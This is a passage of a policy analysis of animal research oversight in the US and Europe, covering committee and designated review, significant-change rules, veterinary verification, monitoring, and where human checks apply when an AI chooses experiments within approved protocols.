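The difference between home and outside committees is harder to explain away. Plous and Herzog concluded that committees "will rarely disapprove of protocols that other committees feel should be rejected". Home committees may favor their colleagues, or they may know the laboratory and have already settled in conversation some of the points that puzzled outside reviewers reading the form.

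Another objection is that committees follow different procedures, so two of them might judge a protocol alike and still record different decisions. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) describes how Plous and Herzog addressed this objection by comparing the separate ratings behind the decisions. The committees disagreed significantly on every aspect except the animals' expected pain, the only one for which they had detailed criteria, so differences in procedure can't fully explain the different decisions. Dresser (1989) had found something similar when 32 US committees reviewed four invented protocols. They broadly agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less on how to judge whether the use of animals was justified.

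The protocols in the 2001 study are 25 years old and dealt only with behavior, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to a brain-injection project today. The finding about pain probably generalizes better, since it makes sense that people agree more when they use the same scale.

### Approval rates

A 98% approval rate is, on its own, weak evidence that committees approve protocols without real scrutiny, though it is often taken as proof. As Varga notes, nobody has established what share of protocols a good committee would reject, and investigators who know the rules won't submit hopeless ones.

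Varga reports that Hau and colleagues examined Swedish committee records from 1989 to 2000 and found that the committees approved the great majority of applications, but 18.1% only after modifications. Most of the modifications were refinements, which are changes that make procedures easier on the animals.

At Washington University, the committee office approved 98% of the submissions it processed in fiscal 2022 and 90% (1,884 of 2,082) in fiscal 2026. Those totals include amendments, and submissions that weren't approved may have been withdrawn or still under review. A rejection rate would be meaningless for designated review because the reviewer can't reject a submission.

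### One reader compared with a meeting

None of this research compares one designated reviewer with a full committee on the same protocols. Plous and Herzog compared committees with one another, and designated review isn't among the themes that Milford and colleagues drew from their twelve studies in 2025. Any conclusion about the effect of delegating review is therefore an inference, and the evidence supports two rather different ones.

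If two committees can't agree on a protocol, review at a meeting is not very reliable, and replacing it with one careful reader may lose little. That reader may even take more care, knowing that nobody else is checking. But Varga describes a workshop exercise in which individuals scored the costs and benefits of experiments very differently. An unusually lenient reviewer who could be outvoted in a group would decide the case alone.

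A meeting also brings in people who notice different things, some of which a single reviewer might miss. Milford and colleagues describe an analysis of 87 discussions at ten US committees. Veterinarians and chairs made the most comments per person, while scientists were more likely than others to raise the choice of species, the number of animals and the research team's skills. According to *Tough Decisions on Protocol Review* (2017), a column on OLAW's website, members most often discussed statistics, study design, anesthetics and how often to monitor the animals.

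The closest thing to direct evidence is a Canadian study in which Schuppli and Fraser interviewed 28 committee members at four universities. According to Varga's summary, they concluded that heavy workloads, the type of review process and the lack of full participation may all influence review. This supports the worry about delegation, but the study relies on members' own accounts and doesn't measure how much worse the decisions were.

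Some critics think review has more basic problems than the choice of route. In *Institutional animal care and use committees*, Pippin, Bailey and colleagues (2025) recommend reviewers with expertise in the subject and fewer conflicts of interest. They also argue that funders and journals shouldn't treat approval as evidence that a study met any ethical standard beyond the legal minimum. It could well be easier to get a specialist reviewer under designated review, where the chair picks the reader, than at a meeting where most voting members work in other fields.

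Delegating review looks riskiest when the reviewer must judge whether using the animals is worthwhile, and safer when the reviewer applies a shared pain scale or a list of accepted drugs.

### After the approval date

Suppose one designated member approved the smell-learning protocol, which is lawful if no other member called for a meeting. That one person authorized the full range of experiments the protocol allows for three years, but can't have seen the AI's experiment because the AI chose it a year later.

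By then the protocol has been approved, so members can no longer use the approval rules to call it to a full review. A member can still raise a welfare concern or bring the project up at a later meeting, but the laboratory doesn't have to wait for either. Unless the AI's experiment counts as a change to the protocol, no one on the committee, including the reviewer, has to see it before the mice receive the drug.

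## Which changes to an approved protocol go back to a person?

The AI's experiment in the smell-learning project uses a listed drug below the maximum dose, so it requires no change to the protocol. If the AI had chosen a fifth drug, the laboratory would have had to ask someone. Federal rules require the committee to review "proposed significant changes" before a laboratory makes them, and NIH says institutions should report any made without the committee's approval. The main source on what counts as "significant" is a short NIH notice, *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014).

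### The 2014 notice

Under the notice, a change is significant if it harms or could harm the animals' welfare. Some changes with no direct effect on welfare also count as significant. NIH then sorts changes by who must handle them.

Full committee review or designated-member review is compulsory for a change:

- from surgery that the animal does not wake up from to surgery that it does;
- that results in greater pain, distress or degree of invasiveness;
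- to housing or use in a place outside the animal program that the committee oversees;
- in species;
- in study objectives;
- in principal investigator;
- that affects the safety of personnel.

A veterinarian authorized by the committee may instead handle changes in:

- anesthesia, pain relief, sedation or experimental substances;
- the method of killing, if the American Veterinary Medical Association's guidelines approve the new one;
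- the duration, frequency, type or number of procedures performed on an animal.

This veterinary route exists only where the committee has already approved a written policy, such as a table of drugs and doses, for the kind of change requested. The veterinarian checks that the request fits the policy and that the policy suits these particular animals, and someone must document the consultation. Any request outside the policy must go to the committee, and the veterinarian may send any other request there too. The veterinarian mostly decides whether the committee has already accepted that kind of change, which is a narrower role than that of a designated member, who decides whether the change is acceptable.

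Increasing the number of animals is also a significant change, but staff may handle it under a policy the committee has approved, without consulting or notifying anyone else. The notice sets no limit on the increase. Staff need no policy to correct typing errors, grammar and contact details. They can also change anyone on a project except the principal investigator, after an administrative check that newcomers have the right training and health enrollment.

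A committee doesn't have to offer the lighter approval routes. Wayne State University's *Review of Significant Changes to Approved Protocols* reserves changes in the duration, frequency, type or number of procedures for the committee. For institutions under the Animal Welfare Act, USDA Animal Care's bulletin *OLAW Issues Guidance on Significant Changes to Ongoing Animal Activities* accepts NIH's guidance.

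### What NIH has added since

The notice is still in effect. The University of California includes it in its list of NIH notices and names no replacement. NIH's guidelines for its own laboratories, revised in April 2026, still cite it.

The background section of NIH's 2023 request for comments explains some of the existing rules. A veterinarian can't use verification to add a procedure that the protocol lacks, even if the committee has approved a standard way of doing it for other protocols. Staff can add animals only if the study's objectives and the reason for using animals stay the same. The policy must also define the limits of the increase and identify, by name or job title, the people who may approve it. A computer system that increased a laboratory's allowance of mice by itself would not meet that last requirement.

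NIH also proposed to confirm that a change can take effect as soon as the veterinarian verifies it, and that nobody has to tell the committee afterwards. But NIH's own laboratories must report these changes, and any increase in the number of animals, to their committees. In its reply to the request, FASEB supported the flexibilities and noted that institutions already use them often (Charalambakis, 2023, *FASEB Responds to OLAW RFI on Streamlining IACUC Protocol Review*).

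### A request at Colorado State

The fullest account of veterinary verification in practice comes from Colorado State University, which had more than 600 active protocols in 2016. Lon Kendall, its attending veterinarian, and Elaine Kim, who coordinated its committee's work, described the system in OLAW's seminar *Implementing Guidance on Significant Changes* (2016). Kendall, Kim and Owiny (2017), in *Veterinary Verification and Consultation*, covered some of the same ground in a journal. A request went through these steps:

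1. The investigator submitted an amendment online.
2. The committee's office checked whether the veterinary policy covered it and, if so, assigned it to a veterinarian.
3. The veterinarian compared the request with the policy, then either verified it, citing the relevant section, or sent it to the committee with a reason.
4. The system emailed the approval to the investigator, who could then make the change.
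5. The office listed the change and the veterinarian's reason in the minutes of the next monthly meeting.

A committee member who objected to an entry in the minutes could call for a review, but the laboratory could continue in the meantime because it already had approval. The veterinarian had to approve these changes before the laboratory made them, while the rest of the committee could only check them afterward.

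In 2016, amendments took an average of 4.5 days by the veterinary route and about 24 days by full or designated review, compared with 6 and 26 days in 2015. The veterinary route handled about 19% of amendments in 2016 and 18% in 2015. It must have been faster partly because the veterinarian got the simpler requests. The university had also recently added earlier checks to its committee reviews because reviewers had been missing problems, and these checks slowed the reviews down.

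In Kendall's examples, an investigator approved to take blood from dogs 1, 12 and 24 hours after a dose could add draws at 4, 16 and 20 hours through the veterinarian, provided the total volume stayed within the policy. But an investigator approved to draw urine from cats' bladders could not add blood draws that way, because taking blood was new to that protocol.

One listener objected to the dog example because a policy that limits only the volume of blood could let a laboratory take 50 milliliters from a dog in a day through fifty separate one-milliliter draws. Kendall agreed that the policy would allow this, but said that in practice the veterinarians would suggest a catheter or send the request to the committee. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the dog was protected by Kendall's judgment rather than by the policy, and software that checked requests against the written limits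 would have approved all fifty draws.

Another listener asked whether all extra blood draws should go to the committee because they cause more pain. Patricia Brown, then OLAW's director, thought not, because the same trained person would be repeating a procedure the committee had approved. Her answer is reasonable for a fourth draw but hard to believe for a fiftieth.

### New procedures and changed procedures

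The rule against adding procedures is hard to apply when it is unclear what counts as one procedure. In a 2017 column in the journal *Lab Animal*, respondents considered whether a veterinarian could add a small implant under the skin to a protocol that had none. One respondent, Etue, argued in *Designated member review* that this might increase invasiveness and possibly even change the study's objectives. OLAW answered that the implant was a new procedure, so it needed full or designated review.

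At the Colorado State seminar, a listener pointed out that a change in the "type" of procedure, read broadly, "could be anything". Kim recalled a discussion about a protocol that says only "fluid collection". If the laboratory collects blood and urine and now wants saliva, that could count as a new procedure or as another type of an approved one. OLAW left such questions to each committee. An investigator who describes procedures in general terms will probably have fewer later changes classed as new procedures.

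Specialists can disagree even about tiny changes, so the route a borderline request takes may depend on who reviews it. In *The Pain and Distress of VVC*, Danridge and Greer (2023) described a fictional researcher whose requested changes include testing the blood sugar of deer mice four times instead of three, using blood from the tail. The veterinarian in the story thinks the extra test increases pain and distress, and two respondents from the University of South Alabama thought the same of all the researcher's additions. Danridge and Greer thought the extra test was most likely suitable for veterinary verification, and OLAW wrote that it "may have qualified".

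### How wide the veterinary lists are

The notice lets each committee decide which changes its veterinarian may verify, and some committees allow a very wide range. *Veterinary Verification of Significant Changes* (2015), a policy that Forsyth, a dental research institute, last reviewed in 2022, covers changes to injection "sites, doses or compounds". The veterinarian and the director of animal care must verify that a change is consistent with the protocol's goals and appropriate in the circumstances. The policy itself sets no maximum dose and lists no compounds, although NIH now expects such a policy to include approved references that set the limits.

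Montana State University's *Veterinary Verification and Consultation Policy*, reviewed in 2025, is more detailed and covers even more changes. The veterinarian can verify a move from animals with normal immune systems to immunodeficient ones, the replacement of one antidepressant with another that works similarly, or a change of behavioral test that involves no unrelieved pain or distress. The veterinarian can also verify the addition of fecal collection, though this seems to conflict with the policy's ban on new procedures. To substitute a similar substance, the investigator must believe in good faith that the change won't make the results highly variable or affect welfare in ways the committee hasn't already reviewed. An AI could suggest the substitute, but a person would still have to hold that belief.

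By contrast, under William & Mary's *Veterinary Verification & Consultation (VVC)*, all members have two weeks to review a significant change and call for a meeting. New pharmaceutical substances need full or designated review, as do changes in "study objectives, experiments, techniques or procedures". NIH's list doesn't include the word "experiments". If a William & Mary protocol describes each experiment separately, a replacement experiment must go back to the committee even when the drug and dose stay the same.

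### The stricter draft of 2014

NIH first proposed stricter rules. The draft in its *Request for Information* (2014), published that March, would have required full or designated review for any change in the frequency, interval, type, number or anatomical location of procedures, or of substances given to the animals. Staff could have added animals only if USDA didn't regulate the species and the total increase was no more than 10%, and they would have had to inform the committee.

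Respondents included AAU and COGR (2014), for the research universities, and AAI (2014), for the immunologists. One commenter accepted the draft's list of changes for committee review but objected to telling the committee about everything staff handled. The commenter thought the benefit would be "infinitely small" because members already received more than they could digest and should concentrate on animal welfare.

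The final notice, in August, was looser. NIH moved changes in substances and in the number of procedures to the veterinary route, and dropped both the 10% cap and the requirement to inform the committee. The notice also left out the phrase "anatomical location", so it no longer specifies who must approve a new injection site.

The commenter was right about typing errors. But adding a line about extra mice to the minutes takes very little effort, and without it members may not notice that a laboratory keeps asking for more.

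When a veterinarian verifies a change, the other committee members lose the chance to call for a meeting beforehand, the safeguard that federal officials defended in their 1990 letter. The review of a particular change isn't necessarily worse, since a veterinarian may well judge a new painkiller better than a designated member whose turn it is.

### The epilepsy protocol, change by change

The invented epilepsy protocol covers 19 gene-therapy vectors, three brain sites, five doses, two survival times and 600 mice. The table shows who must agree before the laboratory departs from that protocol. "Committee review" means full-committee or designated-member review.

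| Change | Who must agree | What could alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another listed vector, at a listed site, dose and survival time | Nobody | A design in the protocol that rules it out, such as testing in stages |
| A vector not on the list | An authorized veterinarian, if a policy covers that class of vector; otherwise committee review | More pain, or a risk to staff from the virus, makes committee review compulsory |
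| A dose above the maximum | An authorized veterinarian, if the dose is within a limit in the policy; otherwise committee review | More pain or distress makes committee review compulsory |
| A new brain target | An authorized veterinarian, if a policy covers injection sites in the brain; otherwise committee review | A more invasive route to the target makes committee review compulsory |
| More than 600 mice | A named member of staff, if the increase is within a limit in the policy; otherwise committee review | A changed objective or reason for using mice makes committee review compulsory |
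| An additional survival surgery, such as implanting electrodes | Committee review | Nothing |
| Rats instead of mice | Committee review | Nothing, though NIH has suggested flagging a change of species for designated review if the objectives stay the same |
| A new study objective | Committee review | Nothing, but someone has to recognize that the objective is new |

These mice already wake up from the surgery in which they receive the vector, so the surgery row concerns a further operation.

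A change needs the same approval whether a person or an AI chooses it, because NIH's categories are based on what will change, not who thought of it. In one of the 2026 cases, an AI agent picked a vector from a list of 19 and chose where in a live mouse's brain to inject it, according to APPSO's *Claude给活鼠做了场脑部手术，Opus 5.5却不肯动手* (2026). Under the US rules, choosing a vector or target needs no further approval if the protocol lists it. If the protocol doesn't list the target, the laboratory has to submit an amendment and wait for approval.

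A UCLA policy updated in August 2025 advises scientists to avoid such requests by building flexibility into their protocols, for example by including alternative methods of taking blood. If the epilepsy laboratory had listed six brain sites instead of three, the AI could have moved to the fourth without anyone's consent.

### When a new hypothesis becomes a new objective

The notice doesn't define "study objectives". NIH's older guidelines for its own laboratories referred to a change in "the overall aims or objectives of the study", and UCLA still writes "overall study objectives". Both phrases suggest the purpose of the whole project, not each idea tested along the way. Treating each new hypothesis as a new objective would be unworkable, since laboratories form new hypotheses all the time.

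Suppose the epilepsy laboratory first tests whether a vector reduces seizures, then whether it works better at one site than another. The second question is a new hypothesis with the same objective. Asking whether the vector also prevents the memory loss that follows seizures is harder to classify. An investigator could call it part of treating epilepsy, but a committee member could fairly reply that the project was about seizures and that studying memory requires different tests and perhaps more mice. Studying the vector's effect on memory in healthy mice looks like a new objective, as the appetite study did.

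One practical test is to replace the old research question with the new one in the original application and check whether the reasons for using mice, the search for alternatives, and the justification for the number of animals still hold. If the investigator would have to rewrite those answers, the committee hasn't reviewed this use of the animals. NIH's condition for adding animals, that the objectives and rationale stay the same, lends some support to this test, but NIH hasn't adopted it for changes in objectives generally.

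A person also has to check whether the purpose of the experiments has changed. A laboratory can program software to reject an unlisted vector or an excessive dose, but these checks can miss a new objective. A study of memory in healthy mice, for example, may use only listed vectors and doses. The amendment process starts when the investigator notices that the purpose has changed. If an AI is choosing the experiments, the investigator may notice only after reading its reasons for choosing them.

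### Small changes that add up

Amendments that each look minor can also add up to a different project. Suppose the epilepsy protocol falls under a policy as broad as Montana State's. Over a year, the veterinarian verifies a vector similar to a listed one, then a memory test in place of an earlier behavioral test, then a switch to immunodeficient mice, and staff add 10% more animals. The project now studies memory in mice with weak immune systems. The committee would surely have wanted to review that change of purpose if the investigator had proposed it all at once, but none of the requests included a new objective.

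The effect of a percentage limit on added animals depends on the number it is measured against. If staff may add 10% to the current total each time, five requests take 600 mice to 966. If they calculate each 10% from the original 600, the total reaches 900. A cap on the total increase, as in NIH's draft, would stop the laboratory at 660. When a listener asked whether an investigator could request a second 10%, Kim and Kendall had no fixed rule. They said they would ask about the investigator's plans and probably suggest another route, which again relies on someone noticing the repeated request. UCLA's chair or vice-chair can approve an increase of up to 50%, measured against the number the committee last approved by full or designated review. Increases approved without such review therefore don't raise the baseline.

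Animals transferred between protocols can also end up in work that no one reviewed as a whole. Colorado State let its veterinarian verify the transfer of sheep to a second protocol. The sheep had recovered from spinal surgery and would undergo a final operation under anesthesia. The committee had approved both protocols but had not necessarily considered using the same sheep in both. In the deer mouse case, OLAW held that each change must be considered for the animals "in the context of their specific protocol". That ruling concerned procedures, not transfers, but its reasoning seems to apply to the sheep too.

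Veterinary verification probably isn't the main cause of drift. If veterinarians had handled the same share of amendments at Washington University as at Colorado State, they would have handled fewer than two of the roughly nine per protocol. Most of the other amendments at Colorado State went to designated review, where a committee member may approve one sensible change after another without comparing the latest version of the protocol with the original.

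Whenever an amendment arrives, reviewers could compare the amended protocol with the last version the committee reviewed in full. The compulsory review every three years serves the same purpose, but it may come after the mice are dead.

None of this helps if the research drifts within the original lists. In the epilepsy project, an AI could gradually move from one set of listed combinations to another, following results that have less and less to do with seizures. It would never need an amendment for a vector, dose or site, so the committee would have no series of requests to review.

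## After approval, must anyone choose or check each experiment?

No US animal welfare rule requires a person to choose or agree to each experiment under an approved protocol. Several people will still be involved in the AI's experiment in the smell-learning project, and some can prevent it. But most of them check whether the laboratory has permission, enough mice and trained staff, or whether it is treating the mice as it promised. The principal investigator is responsible for judging whether the experiment is worth doing, but may leave that judgment to software.

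Suppose the AI's experiment gives ten mice a listed drug at half the maximum dose and ten mice salt water. All twenty need surgery before the injections and smell tests. These are the people involved, roughly in order:

| Person | Gate, monitor or fixed limit | What this person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | No gate required, but answers for the work | The choice of experiment, if the investigator decides to review it |
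| Staff who release the mice | Gate at some institutions; software could apply the same check as a fixed limit | Whether the protocol is active and has enough animals left |
| Staff who add people to the protocol | Gate, once per person | Training |
| Surgeon or technician | No formal gate, though nothing happens without their hands | Conduct, and the choice only informally |
| Attending veterinarian | Monitor | The animals' health and care |
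| Post-approval monitor | Monitor | Whether a procedure matches the protocol |
| Inspectors | Monitor | Facilities, records and compliance |

### The investigator's responsibility for the design

The federal definition makes the principal investigator responsible for the design of the research, which is the closest the rules come to requiring that a person choose the experiments. Under Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Policy and Procedures for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2021), the investigator designs and conducts the studies, directs the staff, ensures that procedures match the protocol and sends the committee a yearly report of results.

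An investigator can be responsible for a design without picking every experiment. In many laboratories, graduate students and postdocs choose some of the experiments and the investigator hears about them at the next group meeting, which nobody treats as a violation.

The definition sets no point at which the work must wait for the investigator. One could still read it more strictly and argue that an investigator may delegate design to a student but not to software, so an investigator who accepts whatever the AI proposes is no longer designing anything. NIH's *Notice on Update to Guidance on Prompt Reporting to OLAW* (2026) gives sixteen examples of situations that institutions must report. Failing to choose an experiment personally isn't one of them, though NIH warns that the list is incomplete.

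The more natural reading is that the investigator is responsible for the AI's choice but doesn't have to agree to it beforehand. If the AI picks a drug the protocol doesn't list and the laboratory injects it, the investigator can't blame the software. That is a strong practical reason to read the AI's proposals, or at least to program the protocol's limits into the AI.

For species covered by the Animal Welfare Act, the investigator has also promised in writing not to duplicate earlier experiments unnecessarily. If an AI repeated a published study for no good reason, the investigator would be breaking that promise. But the investigator makes the promise once, in the application, and does not have to renew it for each experiment.

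For formal safety studies that support applications to the Food and Drug Administration, however, the agency's good laboratory practice rules require a written plan for each study, signed by the person who directs it.

### Releasing the mice

Under UC Davis' *Animal Acquisition and the Animal Tracking System (ATS)* (2025), a laboratory that needs twenty mice for surgery can order them only through an approved purchaser. The purchaser must first check that the protocol has enough animals left in its balance, a step UC Davis calls a "control point". A facility manager, the veterinary staff or the committee's office must also approve the transaction.

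No mice arrive without this person's approval, but the check mostly consists of comparing the order with the protocol's allowance. If the smell-learning laboratory has used 180 of its 300 mice, an order for twenty more is acceptable regardless of the experiment's scientific merit. UToledo's *Protocol Tracking* describes a similar check on every order, with warnings to the investigator when a protocol reaches about 80% of its allowance, which here would be 240 mice.

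Federal rules don't require a person to do this. UCLA's *Tracking Animal Numbers* explains that the rules imply institutions must keep count but let them choose the method. In *Once Used, Twice Counted*, officials from NIH and the USDA said much the same in response to Danridge's column about a fictional university that deducted the same mice from two successive protocols. A university could therefore let software release animals up to the approved total, which would replace a person's check with a fixed limit.

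The approval requirement also applies to orders rather than experiments, so a laboratory could buy 100 mice at once and use them in five experiments. A laboratory that breeds its own mice may place no orders at all. At UC Davis, it must record newborn animals at least every three months, and any animal before experimental use, but the policy doesn't list births among the transactions that need approval.

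At UC Davis, nobody has to approve giving mice a different drug from the list, but a person must approve some moves. Before researchers transfer mice from one protocol to another, someone must read the relevant parts of both protocols and confirm that they provide for the transfer. Researchers also need a person's approval to take mice to a laboratory outside the animal facility and bring them back.

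### Qualified staff

USDA regulations (*Research Facilities*, eCFR) make the institution responsible for ensuring that "scientists, research technicians, animal technicians, and other personnel" involved with the animals are qualified.

Universities apply this by checking each new person. UCLA's *Personnel Qualifications* requires an online examination, training for the particular species, and training in sterile technique for anyone doing surgery from which animals recover. People may not start until the committee's office has added them to the protocol. Texas A&M's *Guidelines for Animal Protocol Participation and Handling* (2024) also requires training specific to the study, after the committee has approved the person and before the animal work begins.

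Whoever places the tubes in the smell-learning mice has therefore already been approved by a person, perhaps a year earlier, and does not need new approval because the AI's experiment uses the same surgery.

### Is the AI personnel, equipment or neither?

An AI that only chooses experiments is almost certainly not "personnel". The regulations require training in subjects such as handling animals, sterile surgery and reporting poor care, and they protect employees who report violations from reprisals. These provisions make sense only for people. Introducing the AI is therefore not a change of personnel. The AI also can't become the principal investigator, because the federal definition describes that role as held by an employee or other person associated with the institution.

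Even a human scientist who chose experiments from a desk might face few training requirements. UCLA's certification focuses on people in "direct contact with live animals". In June 2026, ACHE added a category for people who enter the animal facility only to do test-tube or computer work. They must complete a shortened orientation and enroll in the occupational health program, but they don't need the full training. Brookhaven does require the protocol to identify everyone working on it, including other investigators, so the desk scientist would probably be listed. If an AI replaced that scientist, the protocol might change only by listing one fewer person.

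The answer is less clear when the AI drives the instrument, for example by controlling a motorized injector and deciding when the needle moves. The regulations require "personnel conducting procedures" to be trained, which implies that someone is conducting them. On the simplest reading, the injector and its software are equipment, and the person who sets up and starts the injector is conducting the procedure. That person would need to know how to run the machine safely and what to do if it fails.

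A skeptical committee could reply that if the technician has gone home when the machine gives an injection, no qualified person is conducting the procedure. The regulations don't settle this. But automated injection seems an obvious thing to include in the application's description of what will happen to the animals. If the approved protocol describes injection by hand, switching to an unattended machine could well be a significant change, because nobody would be there to notice a mouse in trouble. The committee would then have to approve the machine, though not each injection it gave.

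### Official statements on AI

US officials could clear this up with a short notice. But NIH's animal welfare office, AAALAC International (the private body that accredits animal research programs) and US universities seem to have made no public statement on AI choosing or carrying out animal experiments. The USDA's regulations on committees, staff qualifications and veterinary care did not mention AI in June 2026. UCLA's *ARC Policies*, a list updated that month, has about fifty entries, including policies on toe-clipping and video recording. None has AI in its title, although the text of a policy might still mention it.

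Existing statements deal largely with paperwork and review. In Britain, the Animals in Science Committee's *Generative AI in animals in science* (2026), a letter to a government minister, discusses AI in licensing and ethical oversight. *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026), from Advarra, a company that sells research review services, argues for guidance on using AI to prepare and review proposals, including those that go to animal committees.

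The ordinary rules still apply, but there is no specific federal instruction for a laboratory to tell its committee that an AI is choosing among listed drugs.

### The people who watch the work

Once the experiment starts, the attending veterinarian is the monitor most likely to help a particular mouse. The Animal Welfare Act regulations require daily observation of every animal. Someone other than the veterinarian may do this, but that person must have a direct and frequent way to report problems to the veterinarian. The *Guide*, which applies to NIH-funded mouse work, also recommends daily observation.

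At Brookhaven, the veterinarian, the committee's chair and the investigator may each stop a study over animal welfare or a departure from the protocol. Other committee members may stop a study that endangers staff. The stated grounds for stopping a study do not include a poor choice of experiment.

Post-approval monitors check whether people do what the protocol describes. ACHE set up a formal program in March 2026. Two voting committee members read the protocol, arrange a time with the laboratory and watch a procedure. They check things like anesthesia, sterile technique, doses and record-keeping. A procedure may be selected for reasons such as a new technique, new staff or a major amendment. Each selected procedure gets a visit at least once every three years, or as often as yearly if the committee sees more risk.

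These visits should catch a surgeon who skips the painkiller, but they are much less likely to reveal anything about the AI's choices, because the monitors watch a procedure and may see only one of the experiments that use it. A monitor who compared the dose with the protocol would find it well below the maximum. The laboratory also knows when the monitors are coming, so the visit is better evidence of the staff's ability than of their usual practice.

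The committee inspects facilities every six months, so it could easily miss an entire twenty-mouse experiment. Institutions can use OLAW's *Semiannual Program Review and Facility Inspection Checklist* (2026) for these inspections.

Outside visits to mouse laboratories are much rarer. *Assessing Efforts to Improve Animal Research* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NIH generally visited eight to twelve of about 1,200 institutions a year from 2018 through 2023. NIH made only three visits in 2020 and none in 2021 because of the pandemic. It mostly visits institutions where it has a reason to go.

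The USDA inspects more often. *Top Noncompliances from an OLAW, USDA, and AAALAC Perspective*, a 2022 seminar by Morse, Tubbs, Wolff and colleagues, reports 1,247 inspections in 2021, when 1,089 research facilities were registered. But USDA inspectors would not check the smell-learning experiment, because it uses purpose-bred mice.

### What the violation reports contain

NIH relies mainly on institutions to monitor and report on themselves. GAO found that NIH closed about 3,150 cases of noncompliance from 2021 through 2023, a little under one per institution per year. The most common categories were:

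- failure to follow the protocol, in about 1,210 cases (38%);
- failure to follow the institution's policies or procedures, in 1,110 (35%);
- neglect or abuse, in 590 (19%);
- a significant change made without approval, in 490 (16%).

Unauthorized or unqualified staff figured in about 140 cases. One case can fall into several categories, so the percentages can't be added together.

According to Morse and colleagues, the three problems institutions reported most often were departures from the rules on anesthesia or pain relief, departures from those on killing animals, and animals found without food or water. In one of their training scenarios, cage cards showed that rats had received one painkiller after surgery, although the protocol required two. The rats showed no sign of pain, but someone found the discrepancy by comparing the cards with the protocol.

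These figures show that people catch departures from protocols, but not how many they miss, because nobody reports the total number of experiments and most reports come from the institutions themselves. A university with many reports may have careless laboratories or unusually good monitoring.

GAO lists about forty categories, including arson and break-ins, but none for a badly chosen experiment that stayed within its protocol. Most of the common categories involve slips that software might reduce. An injector with a programmed maximum, for example, may well exceed the approved dose less often than a tired technician. But if it carried out a pointless experiment within the protocol, a monitor would have nothing to report.

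Bad results can bring an experiment to the committee's attention. ACHE requires laboratories to report more deaths or illness than the protocol predicted. If the protocol predicted that one mouse in ten would die and the AI's experiment killed six in ten, the laboratory would have to tell the committee, but only after the mice had died. NIH doesn't normally expect a report of deaths or injuries from manipulations within the protocol's parameters, although unexpected outcomes may still require one. An investigator who predicts high mortality across a wide range of doses therefore makes a later report less likely.

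The committee can also stop a project. In one case GAO describes, staff had failed to kill two mice properly and someone found them alive in a freezer. The committee judged this to be part of a pattern and suspended the researcher's protocol. At ACHE, a suspension halts both the research and the purchase of new animals, and only a majority vote at a meeting can lift it.

If an AI makes dull but permitted choices, the committee has no ground under the USDA's regulations to suspend the work, because it still matches the approved description. NIH has stronger penalties, but from 2020 through 2023 it suspended no grants to US institutions over animal welfare violations. By law, it must first give the institution a chance to correct the problem, and NIH says institutions usually do.

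A committee can arrange in advance for a project to need human approval again partway through. When little is known about a procedure, ACHE's committee may approve only a small pilot study. The investigator must report the results in writing, and the committee won't approve the larger study until it has seen them. However, the pilot tests the procedure's effect on the animals and the team's skill, and once the committee approves the larger study, the AI can again choose experiments within it.

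### The check that human hands provide

Most animal experiments have had another check that no rule requires. Someone has to pick up the mouse.

Suppose the technician in the smell-learning project can place tubes in four mice a day. Placing them in the AI's twenty mice then takes a working week. During that week the technician also prepares the drug, labels the cages and perhaps asks why anyone would test this drug at this dose. Other people in the laboratory may need the same surgical equipment, in which case the investigator has to decide whose experiment goes first. A weak idea could well be dropped at this stage, but how often that happens is hard to know, because a laboratory has no reason to report an experiment it never ran.

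The technician can object to an experiment, and a sensible investigator will listen, but no rule requires the laboratory to wait for the technician's agreement. The regulations forbid reprisals against an employee who reports a violation, but an experiment that wastes twenty mice may not violate any rule.

Automation can remove this check without breaking a rule. The technician would need 75 working days to operate on all 300 mice. A machine that operated on 20 mice a day would finish in 15 days, and the AI could start a new experiment every day without anyone having to decide whether it was worth a week of someone's time.

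Some delays would remain. ACHE says new animals should have at least four days to settle in before a study begins. This gives people time to look at the AI's plan but doesn't require them to. Mice already in the facility may be available at once.

A university that automated the surgery could still require, as local policy, a named person to sign for each experiment before the machine starts. USDA regulations let an institution's officials add their own review to work the committee has approved.

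## Do other countries approve animal experiments one at a time?

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Switzerland all approve projects or protocols, and none requires an outside body to agree to each experiment before it starts. The Netherlands comes closest, because at some Dutch universities an in-house body checks each experiment against the project's license. European and British rules also give trained or named people duties that US rules don't, and a few of these could delay an AI's plan for a particular mouse.

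### Projects and procedures in European law

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) sets rules that member states must write into national law. It applies to live vertebrates, including purpose-bred mice, and to cephalopods such as octopuses, no matter who funds the research.

Under the Directive, a project is "a programme of work having a defined scientific objective" that involves one or more procedures. A procedure is any scientific or educational use of an animal that may cause at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as a properly inserted needle. Procedures may take place only within a project, which must be authorized before it begins.

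A project can be almost any size. The European Commission's *Working document on specific articles in Directive 2010/63/EU* (2011), which records how national authorities agreed to interpret the law, gives examples ranging from a single scientist taking blood from one species to a whole department's drug discovery program, with many scientists and species. Approval for the smallest projects in effect covers one experiment, but the Directive doesn't require applicants to keep their projects small.

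"Procedure" has a broader meaning in Europe than in the US protocols described so far. If a scientist implants a blood-pressure sensor in an animal, lets it recover and then injects a test drug, those steps make up one procedure because they serve one purpose. Surgery, injections and smell tests on one of the smell-learning mice would probably count as one procedure too.

### Weighing harm against benefit

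Before authorizing a project, the authorities must weigh the animals' suffering against the expected benefit to people, animals or the environment. The European Commission's *Working document on Project Evaluation and Retrospective Assessment* (2013) adds the likelihood of success to these considerations. A project that aims to cure a disease but will probably fail is therefore harder to justify than its goal alone would suggest.

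The authorities also put each procedure in one of four severity classes: non-recovery (the animal never wakes from the anesthetic), mild, moderate or severe. The class reflects the worst that any single animal may go through, and applicants must also estimate the severity expected for all the animals. The Directive bans severe pain or distress that is likely to last and can't be relieved, though a member state may provisionally allow exceptions under a safeguard clause.

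This weighing requires some knowledge of the design. Under the 2013 guidance, applicants should explain how each study will contribute to the objectives and the order of the work. The epilepsy laboratory's staged plan would do this much better than its four lists and a total. Once the authorities had approved the staged plan, an AI that departed from the stages would breach the authorization even if every dose stayed in range. However, the guidance isn't binding, and it allows the level of detail to vary with the type of project.

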